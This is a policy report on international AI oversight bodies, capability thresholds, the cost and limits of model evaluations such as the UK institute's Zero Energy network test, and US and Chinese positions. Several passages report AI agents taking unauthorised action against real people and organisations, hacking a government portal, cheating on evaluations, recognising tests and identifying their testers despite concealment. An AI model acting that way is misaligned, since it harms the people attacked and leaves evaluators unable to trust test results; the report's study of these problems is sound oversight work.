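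Any fixed threshold becomes obsolete as training methods become more efficient. One treaty proposal would have governments review the threshold at least once a year, and other researchers suggest doing so every couple of months. Experts also disagree about what to count. Like perplexity, a threshold that covers only pretraining doesn't account for the large improvements a developer can make to a model afterwards.

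A capability threshold would be closer to the actual concern, but developers can apply it confidently only after building and testing the model. Test results can also change with the wording of a question. The review cites Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions correctly without being able to help a novice make a weapon.

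A forum limited to foundation models would need to talk to only a few companies. It would lose that advantage if it covered whole deployed systems, because it would also have to deal with the many companies that build products on other developers' models. The whole system would be the most realistic boundary, though, and it is what the UN Panel wants evaluators to examine.

A forum's membership rules can be less precise than a law's, because a regulated company has to know whether a duty applies to it, while a forum's organisers can invite another company at any time. They could start with developers whose models exceed a compute threshold, add any whose models an AI institute considered close to the frontier, and review the list at every meeting. For incidents, the type of model would matter less than what happened. If a small model with powerful tools broke into a hospital's computers,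 members should discuss it whether or not the model met a formal definition.

### Objections and replies

Critics would fear that the companies could take over the forum. Developers know their models far better than most officials do, and their staff would probably draft many of the technical papers. Kaplan's reply to OpenAI offers some reassurance, because it shows that rivals have reasons to expose weaknesses in one another's proposals. But rivals also share some interests, such as in limits that none of them will reach soon or rules too expensive for new competitors. Governments could reduce the danger by hearing the companies' evidence and then drawing conclusions without the companies. The scientists should declare any financial ties to developers, and the forum should publish its conclusions, apart from details that would help attackers.

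Exclusion is harder to avoid, because the forum's speed would come partly from its small size. Norway, a wealthy country that joined the September call for international oversight, would have no seat in a forum with the G20's membership because it belongs to neither the G20 nor the EU. Most African countries would depend on the African Union to represent them. Rotating seats and an annual report to the Global Dialogue would help, but governments that hear about a decision afterwards have less influence than those that took part in it. The forum should send warnings about incidents to every affected country, including non-members.

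The most serious objection to a forum with no panel is that its members would be talking without facts. The Safety Report and the UN Panel could give them a common starting point, but members could not have learned from either in November whether OpenAI's scores were comparable with Anthropic's. The UN Panel itself calls the institutions that would independently assess capabilities and risks "embryonic". To answer such questions, the forum would need a few engineers, perhaps on loan from AI institutes, rather than a full panel. The engineers would need enough access to check the companies' figures. If developers refused that access, the forum could still be useful for sharing warnings and agreeing on terms, but its members should not adopt a capability limit they could not check.

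## What can a body assess with little technical capacity of its own?

The number of engineers an assessment body needs depends on where it gets its evidence. It can read published research, question developers, pay someone else to test a model, or run the tests itself. The cost rises steeply from the first of these options to the last.

### Four levels of capacity

| Needs | Reading published work | Questioning developers | Commissioning tests | Running tests |
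|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Researchers and editors | A few people who have run tests themselves | A small team to specify the test and check the results | Dozens of engineers, plus specialists in fields such as cybersecurity |
| Computing power | Hardly any | Hardly any | The contractor's, at a price | A lot, especially for long tasks |
| Model access | None | None | The contractor needs it | Direct access, preferably before release |
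| Security | Normal office precautions | Safe storage for confidential answers | The same, plus checks on the contractor | Sealed test environments and protection for unreleased models |
| Legal protection | Little beyond the usual rules for publishing | Confidentiality agreements | A contract on access, publication and liability | Permission for tests that normal terms of use forbid, and rules on who pays for any damage |

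A body that only reviews existing research can show where studies agree, explain why others conflict and point out what nobody has measured, but its evidence has gaps because developers keep some information secret.

A panel can fill some of these gaps by questioning developers, which takes few resources. If a company announces that its model passed a safety test, the panel can ask which version was tested, how many attempts were made and whether the safeguards were on. Resolution 79/325 does not prevent the UN Panel from asking, although no company has to answer. Answers given in confidence would have limited use because readers could not check them, but the Panel could publish its questions with a list of the companies that replied.

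Specialist organisations already test models for cybersecurity and other risks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, for example, is a study of an OpenAI model by Irregular, a private evaluator. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges in Irregular's main test suite and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top tier. An international body could pay for a study like this without employing testers, but it would still need someone who could tell a good test from a bad one. The contractor would also need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. If the contractor also works for developers, the contract should state that developers cannot block publication.

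Staff who run their own tests can change the settings, repeat a strange result and read the full record of what the model did. They also risk an accident. During a routine cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, agents that the AI Security Institute was testing took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, and on 1 October described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. A UN office without secure systems would be unwise to run such tests.

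### Where existing bodies stand

The UN Panel works almost entirely by reading. When the UN General Assembly set up the Panel, it asked the Secretary-General to provide staff support "within existing resources and mandates", so the Panel got no new money for a technical team. The Assembly encouraged governments, companies, foundations and others to make voluntary contributions, provided that these are public.

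The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI relies on donations, and three governments and the Omidyar Network Fund had contributed by July 2026. The panel lists 21 people in its secretariat. Three, all from the UN University, help with editing and drafting, and another three work on communications. Nine are rapporteurs from other UN bodies, such as UNESCO and the ITU. The others handle coordination, fundraising and logistics. Nobody on the list has a testing role, and relying on donations would make it hard for the panel to offer engineers permanent jobs.

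The UK AI Security Institute has far greater means. It puts its funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100, and it has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. In May 2024 its technical team had just passed 30 researchers, so a government willing to pay can build this capacity fairly quickly. According to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026), the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers.

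| Body | People | Money | Means of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | 40 members and a secretariat of 21 | Existing UN resources and donations of undisclosed size | None |
| Safety Report, 2026 edition | More than 30 writers and a secretariat of 14 | Mostly British support, with no published budget in its rules | None of its own, although nine of the secretariat work at the UK institute |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | £66 million a year | National supercomputers and access to models before release |

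The British figures are a poor guide to what other AI institutes can afford. In its job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, the AI Security Institute calls itself the largest and best-funded team in the world working on advanced AI risks.

The UK institute's £66 million a year, divided by 100 technical employees, gives a rough upper limit of £660,000 each, including a share of its other costs. At that rate, a team of five would cost an international body up to £3.3 million a year. A group of governments could easily pay this, but it would not provide the supercomputers or earn the developers' trust. Even the UK institute has described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

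### What one evaluation took

In late 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. The models had to get past the network's defences without human help. Unlike in earlier simulations, the institute had not planted a weakness for them to find. It published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

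Most of the effort went into preparation. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute took five months to design, build and secure the network. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. OpenAI provided GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and the institute tested it from 10 to 13 November. The institute switched off the cybersecurity safeguards on all three models, so it measured what the models could do, which may be much more than a member of the public could get them to do.

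| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

If each of the 23 successful runs had cost the median amount, the total would have been about $7,000, which even a small organisation could afford. Such an organisation would have had more trouble finding specialists to build the network or persuading OpenAI to hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards off. It would also have needed to work fast. Twelve 15-hour runs would take more than a week if done one after another, so the institute must have carried out several at once to finish in four days.

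The preparation also has to start again sooner than planned. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that his staff had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The two Astra models now differ on Zero Energy only in time and cost.

A setup error makes the result harder to interpret. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models began with more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though without any passwords. In effect, they started like an intruder who already had a foothold. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no security team watching it, no cloud systems and no real users. The institute plans to test entry from outside and movement within the network separately next time.

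The institute describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than this test required. That is fair for an attack that starts inside a network, but less clear for one that starts outside, because the error made that part easier. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol failed under the same general conditions, which suggests a real advance between the two generations.

### Why good tests can still mislead

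Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and a test is hard to hide from an agent that can explore its surroundings. In April 2026 the UK institute placed an agent in an isolated environment on its research platform and tried to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

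Models also cheat on tests, and in July the institute reported finding cheating in all of its cybersecurity evaluations. Cheating can raise a model's score if it finds a loophole in the test, or lower the score if it spends its effort looking for one. Testers can catch some cheating by reading the transcripts, which record each step a model took. But agents that work for hours produce very long transcripts, so reading them takes either many staff or software that the staff also have to check.

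Results also depend on how much computing the testers allow. The UK institute found that raising the limit changed how capable agents appeared, how difficult a task they could solve and how fast frontier AI seemed to be advancing. Its researchers warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A body with a small budget is therefore more likely to underestimate a danger than to exaggerate it.

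The way testers count successes can matter just as much. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, an easier simulated network, in three of ten attempts, according to the AI Security Institute. One laboratory could accurately report this result as a 30% success rate, and another could report that the model had solved the test. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Irregular used the "at least once" measure for some of its results, and by that measure GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 challenges. Readers need to know the number of attempts to interpret such a figure.

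A small number of runs also leaves a lot of room for chance. If runs are independent and the model succeeds on each with probability *p*, it will succeed on all *n* runs with probability *pⁿ*. Setting *pⁿ* equal to 5% gives the lowest success rate that is reasonably compatible with success on every run. The same method gives an upper limit on the success rate when every run fails.

| Number of runs | If all succeed, the true rate is probably at least | If all fail, the true rate is probably at most |
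|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 12 | 78% | 22% |
| 50 | 94% | 6% |

Twelve successes are therefore good evidence that a model can do something reliably, but twelve failures are much weaker evidence that it cannot. Even after 50 failures, the model might succeed once in every 17 tries, and an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

The tested model may also differ from the one people use. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI tightened some safeguards when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, after the institute had tested a version without them. An evaluation with the safeguards off shows how much harm they have to prevent, but finding out whether they work takes a separate test.

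Two sound evaluations of the same model can give very different impressions. GPT-6 Astra overcame the UK institute's hardest network in every completed run but solved none of Irregular's top-tier challenges. These results don't conflict, because the tests set different tasks, but they show that a label such as "hardest" is a poor guide to a model's ability.

### The network of AI institutes

Ten governments and institutions share some of this work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it to reflect a stronger focus on the science of measurement and made the United Kingdom its coordinator,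 according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The Network's first three joint exercises were mainly about how to test, and only secondarily about the models:

| Exercise | Subject | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | One open-weight model, Llama-3.1 405B, on three public question sets | United States, United Kingdom and Singapore |
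| February 2025 | How well models follow safety rules in different languages | Led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, with six other members |
| July 2025 | AI agents, in relation to data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity | Led by the same three, with other members |

In the first exercise, technical staff from the three countries met weekly. They recorded how much randomness they allowed in the model's answers, how long the answers could be and how they worded the questions. They also used two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes used these records to discuss how differences in method had affected the results. Even with the same model and questions, laboratories cannot expect their scores to match unless they first agree on such details.

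The second exercise extended the problem to other languages and aimed to work towards a common method, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Kenya among the participants. A network limited to countries with frontier developers would have excluded Kenya. Members without large computing budgets can still contribute speakers who notice when translation changes a question's meaning.

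The Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the third exercise, which was technically harder because agents take many steps and use tools. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that only three members ran the cybersecurity part. Others may have preferred another subject, but having ten members does not mean having ten laboratories able to run every kind of test.

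Members turned some of these lessons into a guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It explains why laboratories that follow good practice can still get different scores. Laboratories should always mark answers by the same criteria, but to find out the most a model can do, they may need to word the questions differently for each model, because a prompt that suits one may work badly for another. The guide calls this "capability elicitation" and warns that testers who do it poorly can seriously misjudge a model. It therefore says testers should record every change they make and its effect on the results.

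The guide covers only existing tests that software can mark automatically. It leaves out agents, safeguards, models' tendencies to behave in certain ways, studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, and how to interpret results. A government could follow all of its advice and still have little guidance on an evaluation like Zero Energy. Members plan to concentrate on agents next.

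They have agreed more readily on principles than on details. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists five open questions and eight points of agreement from early 2026, including that testers should set clear objectives, make their work repeatable and state how uncertain their results are. By July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), individual institutes had published papers on three of the open questions: Singapore on testing whole systems, Canada on what testers should disclose, and France on priorities when resources are short. Each paper gives one institute's view and does not bind the others.

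The British and American institutes have gone further by jointly evaluating particular models. They tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in 2024, and the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. These tests are evidence that two governments can share the work, but not that they would have reached the same results separately. Checking that would require two institutes to fix the settings in advance, test the same model without consulting each other and publish both results. Governments would learn more about the reliability of evaluations from such an experiment than from another statement of principles.

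### What small means allow

A panel with no laboratory can compare evaluation methods. If the UN Panel's next report covers the two evaluations of GPT-6 Astra, for example, it could explain which differences in their results come from the tasks, the number of attempts or the computing budget. Neither evaluator has much reason to make this comparison itself. Where specialists cannot explain a difference, the Panel could publish the disagreement and name an experiment that might settle it.

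A panel can also improve the evidence it receives by publishing a disclosure template. A useful one would ask testers for:

- the exact version of the model, and whether the public can use it;
- which safeguards were on, and what tools and internet access the model had;
- the number of attempts and successes, and the computing budget for each attempt;
- how many transcripts people read, and any signs of cheating or of the model recognising the test;
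- who paid for the test, who provided access, and who could ask for changes before publication.

Members of the Network did not agree on how flexible such templates should be, because evaluations vary so much. A short list of compulsory questions with an open section for everything else would be a reasonable compromise. The UN Panel would not need the Network's consent to apply such a template to the evidence it cites. It could still quote a company that left questions blank, but note the omissions. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, except for details that would help someone cause harm, such as data on biological or cyber threats. The template above requires none of these details.

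Borrowing staff would cost less than creating a technical department. The Panel's three drafters from the UN University already answer to it on the content of its reports, and engineers on loan from AI institutes could work the same way. Until governments arrange these loans, the Panel can consult outside experts informally, as resolution 79/325 allows. An engineer should not be the only judge of work by their own institute, so the Panel would need engineers from at least two institutes.

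The Panel could also ask institutes to run tests. In Tech Policy Press in July 2026, Rebecca Finlay proposed linking the Network with the Panel so that a wider group of countries could help decide what to measure and how. For example, the Panel could ask institutes to check safeguards in languages that developers rarely test. Panel members could find speakers of those languages to review the answers, while the institutes supplied the engineers and computing power. The link would also bring in experts whom the institutes seldom work with, because the Panel has members from China and India, which are not in the Network.

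A small technical team could run some tests without anyone's permission by downloading open-weight models. The UK's AI Security Institute found in July that two of the best, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cybersecurity skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Testing them could give the team an independent, if late, picture of what the leading companies' models can do. The delay may be longer now. The institute cautioned that its comparison could not show whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps in closed models' abilities, and Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models.

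A body with little technical capacity would have to choose its tests carefully. France's institute recommends deciding first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then starting with a cheap test and running more thorough ones only if it finds a signal. The UK institute has released free software that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough and spends the remaining budget where uncertainty is greatest. This saves money on easy questions, but difficult ones are still expensive to test.

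### What small means do not allow

Neither a panel of readers nor a well-equipped team of testers can certify that a model is safe, since a model that fails a dangerous task today may succeed with more time, better tools or different instructions. Thesis9 notes that this is true even of GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt on Zero Energy. Testers can say only that a given version did not do a given thing under stated conditions. If a UN body turned such a finding into a seal of approval, companies would have good reason to advertise it, and governments might relax precautions that the test had never examined.

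A small body also cannot verify a developer's claims on its own. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Outsiders could read these criteria but could not test the model against them, because they had no access to it.

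The UK institute did, and its results support OpenAI's rating on the second criterion. They do not settle the first, because Zero Energy was a simulation. In this case the company reported a danger and testers confirmed it. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability would be much harder to check, because the developer would have an interest in the answer and testers would have to rule out every way of eliciting the ability. They would need access to the model, time to test it before release and the right to publish their findings.

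## Can these bodies work without the United States or without China?

Outside testers' access depends largely on the US and Chinese governments, because nearly every frontier developer has its headquarters in one of those two countries. By the UN Panel's figures, an agreement joined by every country except the United States would cover only about a quarter of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. If every country except China joined, it would cover 85%, but a single developer outside the agreement could still release a dangerous model that harms people in every country inside it.

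A government with frontier developers can also decide who uses those developers' models. In June 2026 the US government put a hold on Anthropic's Fable 5. Tanner and colleagues report that many members of a US-led supply-chain group then wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. The US and Chinese governments also largely determine whether any scientific finding leads to action. If the UN Panel concluded that a way of training agents was unsafe, few other governments would have a developer they could order to stop.

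### The American position

The United States let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote in August 2025, although it could have asked for one. According to the United Nations, at the same meeting it asked for a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. Six months later it opposed the appointment of the UN Panel's members.

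The UN General Assembly appointed the members of its AI panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no vote, so about 60% of the full membership voted for the appointments.

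The US representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate". Lovelace wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. President Trump similarly told other leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026).

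In the same speech, Trump acknowledged that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On this view, international rules that slowed American developers would make the United States less safe.

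Lovelace's objection misdescribes the UN Panel, which cannot regulate anything and is not allowed to recommend policies. The objection makes more sense as a worry about what the Panel might lead to. Several governments want binding rules, and the Panel's Co-Chair has called for the licensing of frontier AI. A government that expects to oppose such rules has a reason to oppose an institution that might lead to them. The US government had similar fears about the panel that Canada and France proposed in 2018, but dropped them once it saw the project as a counterweight to China, so its present opposition may not last either.

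The United States took part in the Global Dialogue in Geneva but sent no minister, and Tanner and colleagues describe its participation as "working level". Katie Strickland, a senior adviser from the White House science office, spoke there about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty.

### The June 2026 order

The Trump administration prefers to deal directly with US developers. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a classified process for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the federal government access to these models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out a compulsory licence. It also requires the Treasury to create a clearinghouse through which the government and companies can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

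Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not directly mention testing. The only task it gives officials for the 30 days is to identify which models it covers. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the American AI institute, is only consulted. It is unclear whether the new framework will connect with the institute's testing agreements with five developers.

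This division of labour matters outside the United States because the American AI institute shares some of its work with its foreign counterparts, while an intelligence agency is much less likely to do so. If more of the government's knowledge about unreleased models is classified, a scientific panel will have less evidence to review, whether or not American diplomats attend its briefings.

### China's position

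China supports the UN bodies and is also building its own organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's APEC summit. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the signatories. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) adds Brazil, Cameroon, Ethiopia and Venezuela.

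*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes WAICO's founding agreement as a treaty. Treaties that create organisations usually take effect only after enough signatories have ratified them. Xinhua's announcement gave no date for this and did not mention a budget or staff. WAICO's stated purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". The announced aims do not include a scientific panel, testing models or any authority over developers, so on paper WAICO looks more like a forum with a development programme than a regulator.

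Xi described WAICO as China's answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China presents itself as helping other countries build their own capabilities while its rivals form exclusive clubs. Xi also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. If China divided them equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, each country would get seven or eight places a year. That could make a real difference to a small ministry but not to a national shortage of engineers.

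Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised noted that WAICO had no Western members and few African ones, and regarded its launch as a public relations exercise without clear commitments. Some added that China had done more for other countries' capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy. The last point is hard to dispute, but the discussion took place a week after the signing, too early for any new organisation to have shown results.

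WAICO sits outside the UN system, though its members promise to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. China can support both WAICO and the UN bodies. Supporting the UN bodies constrains China little, because neither can compel a Chinese developer to do anything, and WAICO gives it an alternative if the UN takes a direction it dislikes. As WAICO's host, China can also expect unusual influence over it, as the United Kingdom has had over the Safety Report.

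### Countries without frontier developers

Most governments cannot build a frontier model or expect an invitation to the smaller groups that discuss these models, so the UN may be the only place where many countries can take part in such discussions. When the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called for the "full inclusion of developing countries" and stressed sovereignty, equity and transparency. Guterres similarly said in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

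A seat on one of these bodies lets a government be heard but gives it no power over developers abroad. Some of these countries have other kinds of leverage, such as ports, minerals and growing markets, and the United States and China are both courting them. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains, in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. El Salvador joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the Global Dialogue. Some participants in the discussion feared that Pax Silica and WAICO would together divide the world into two camps, but so far at least some governments have joined more than one group.

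### Three ways round the problem

Governments that want progress despite the rivalry between the United States and China can keep working through bodies open to all countries, form smaller groups, or leave the hardest subjects to those two countries.

| Arrangement | Examples | What it can deliver | What it cannot deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal body with a reluctant power | UN Panel, Global Dialogue | Findings open to everyone, a hearing for every country, help with skills and access | Commitments that the reluctant power does not want |
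| Club | Pax Silica, WAICO, the network of AI institutes | Faster agreement, money for shared projects, joint tests among members that trust one another | Restraint by developers in the country left out |
| Direct talks | US-China dialogue | Incident warnings, understandings on military AI | A voice for other countries, or evidence that they can check |

A reluctant power can cause a universal body more trouble by attending than by staying away. If the Global Dialogue's co-chairs insist on consensus for the common understandings they are to seek in 2027, the United States can block any sentence about limits on frontier models. If they settle for a large majority, the text may be stronger, but the United States, which has authority over most frontier developers, will not have accepted it. Participants in the discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues doubted that the General Assembly could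 achieve much of substance unless the two powers cooperated on specific issues, such as how to respond to incidents with open-weight models. One thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions.

Clubs avoid this difficulty by choosing their members. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. By the end of its second summit in June 2026, it had 24 signatories, including the EU. By then the United States and 34 other nations had also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. The department then offered $1 million to $50 million for each of three projects to develop a system for certifying and tracking shipments of chips and minerals, with a pilot in Panama's ports. The work is practical but has little to do with assessing models. Several participants in the discussion questioned what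 Pax Silica offered its members without a public plan.

The network of AI institutes is more relevant to safety, and its members can do some of their work without China. Its British and American members tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 without needing Beijing's consent, because the developer had released the weights. Tanner and colleagues report that commercial pressure is moving Chinese companies towards a mixture of open and staged releases. Outsiders may then need permission to test the best Chinese models, as they already do with American ones.

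### The US-China talks

The American and Chinese governments agreed to start new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. In July, former American officials argued that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). The first session was held in September as part of a round of trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

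When Xi visited Washington later that month, the governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their two statements, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese one to "AI". The White House had said that both sides agreed to use the new term. The disagreement is trivial, but it suggests that outsiders should be careful about trusting either government's account of what the other has accepted.

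The U.S.-China channel could be very useful if an AI agent escaped from a laboratory in one country and attacked computers in the other, because a quick explanation might prevent the victim from mistaking an accident for an act of war. But the governments have not said which incidents qualify or what they would tell each other, as Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In mid-November they still had not made public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

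Bessent also expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The next round was due in November but had not taken place by the 17th. Neither Xinhua's report of the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen two days later nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks afterwards mentions that it had happened.

The most striking result of the Shenzhen meeting was reported only by Bessent, who told an American television channel that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He applied this to "any military decisions" at one point but only to "major" operations at another, which might not include a drone's choice of a single target. In the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called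 more broadly for coordination on security risks and for AI to remain under human control, and there is no mention of a military agreement. Even an unwritten understanding on this subject would go further than the UN bodies can, since the Assembly excluded military AI from their work.

Talks between rivals also depend on their wider relationship. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in foreign data centres. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal among the threats to the détente. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that others consider the working groups valuable even without a breakthrough, because they could help keep disputes from escalating. Trump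 and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Other countries would benefit from fewer misunderstandings between the United States and China, but a channel between the two governments does not include them. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into an Australian government portal. A US-China alert system would not have obliged either government to warn Australia.

### Can a panel manage without a great power better than a forum can?

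A scientific panel can work more easily without either government, because it depends more on scientists and published research than on governments. The UN Panel has two Chinese members and two American members, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado. The Americans serve in a personal capacity, and the Assembly appointed them in a vote that the United States opposed. Similarly, American researchers and companies continued to work on the 2026 edition of the Safety Report although their government declined to back it.

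A forum cannot replace an absent government with experts from that country. American professors can explain American research to the UN Panel, but they cannot promise at the Global Dialogue that the United States will report incidents or require tests. A majority in the General Assembly was enough to appoint the Panel's members over American opposition, and could be enough to extend its mandate in 2027, but no majority at the UN can make the United States carry out a common understanding that it rejects.

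Kumar and Palmer bring expertise to the panel, but they have no right to see what the National Security Agency learns about unreleased models. A hostile government could also make it harder for its scientists to take part, for instance by cutting their research grants. Even if the panel survives an American boycott, officials in Washington may not read its reports, though its findings on frontier models would matter most there. Without China's participation, foreign scientists could still study Chinese open-weight models, but they would find it harder to learn what Chinese developers test internally and how officials apply the country's rules.

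A forum can recover some influence if the remaining governments use their purchasing power. Suppose 50 countries agreed that their public agencies would buy a model only if its developer published safety results in the languages those agencies use. An American company would then have a commercial reason to run the tests even if its government had refused to sign anything. The US government might threaten to retaliate, and the smallest countries might not be able to withstand the dispute, so the plan would need a few large buyers, such as the EU, India or Brazil, to take part.
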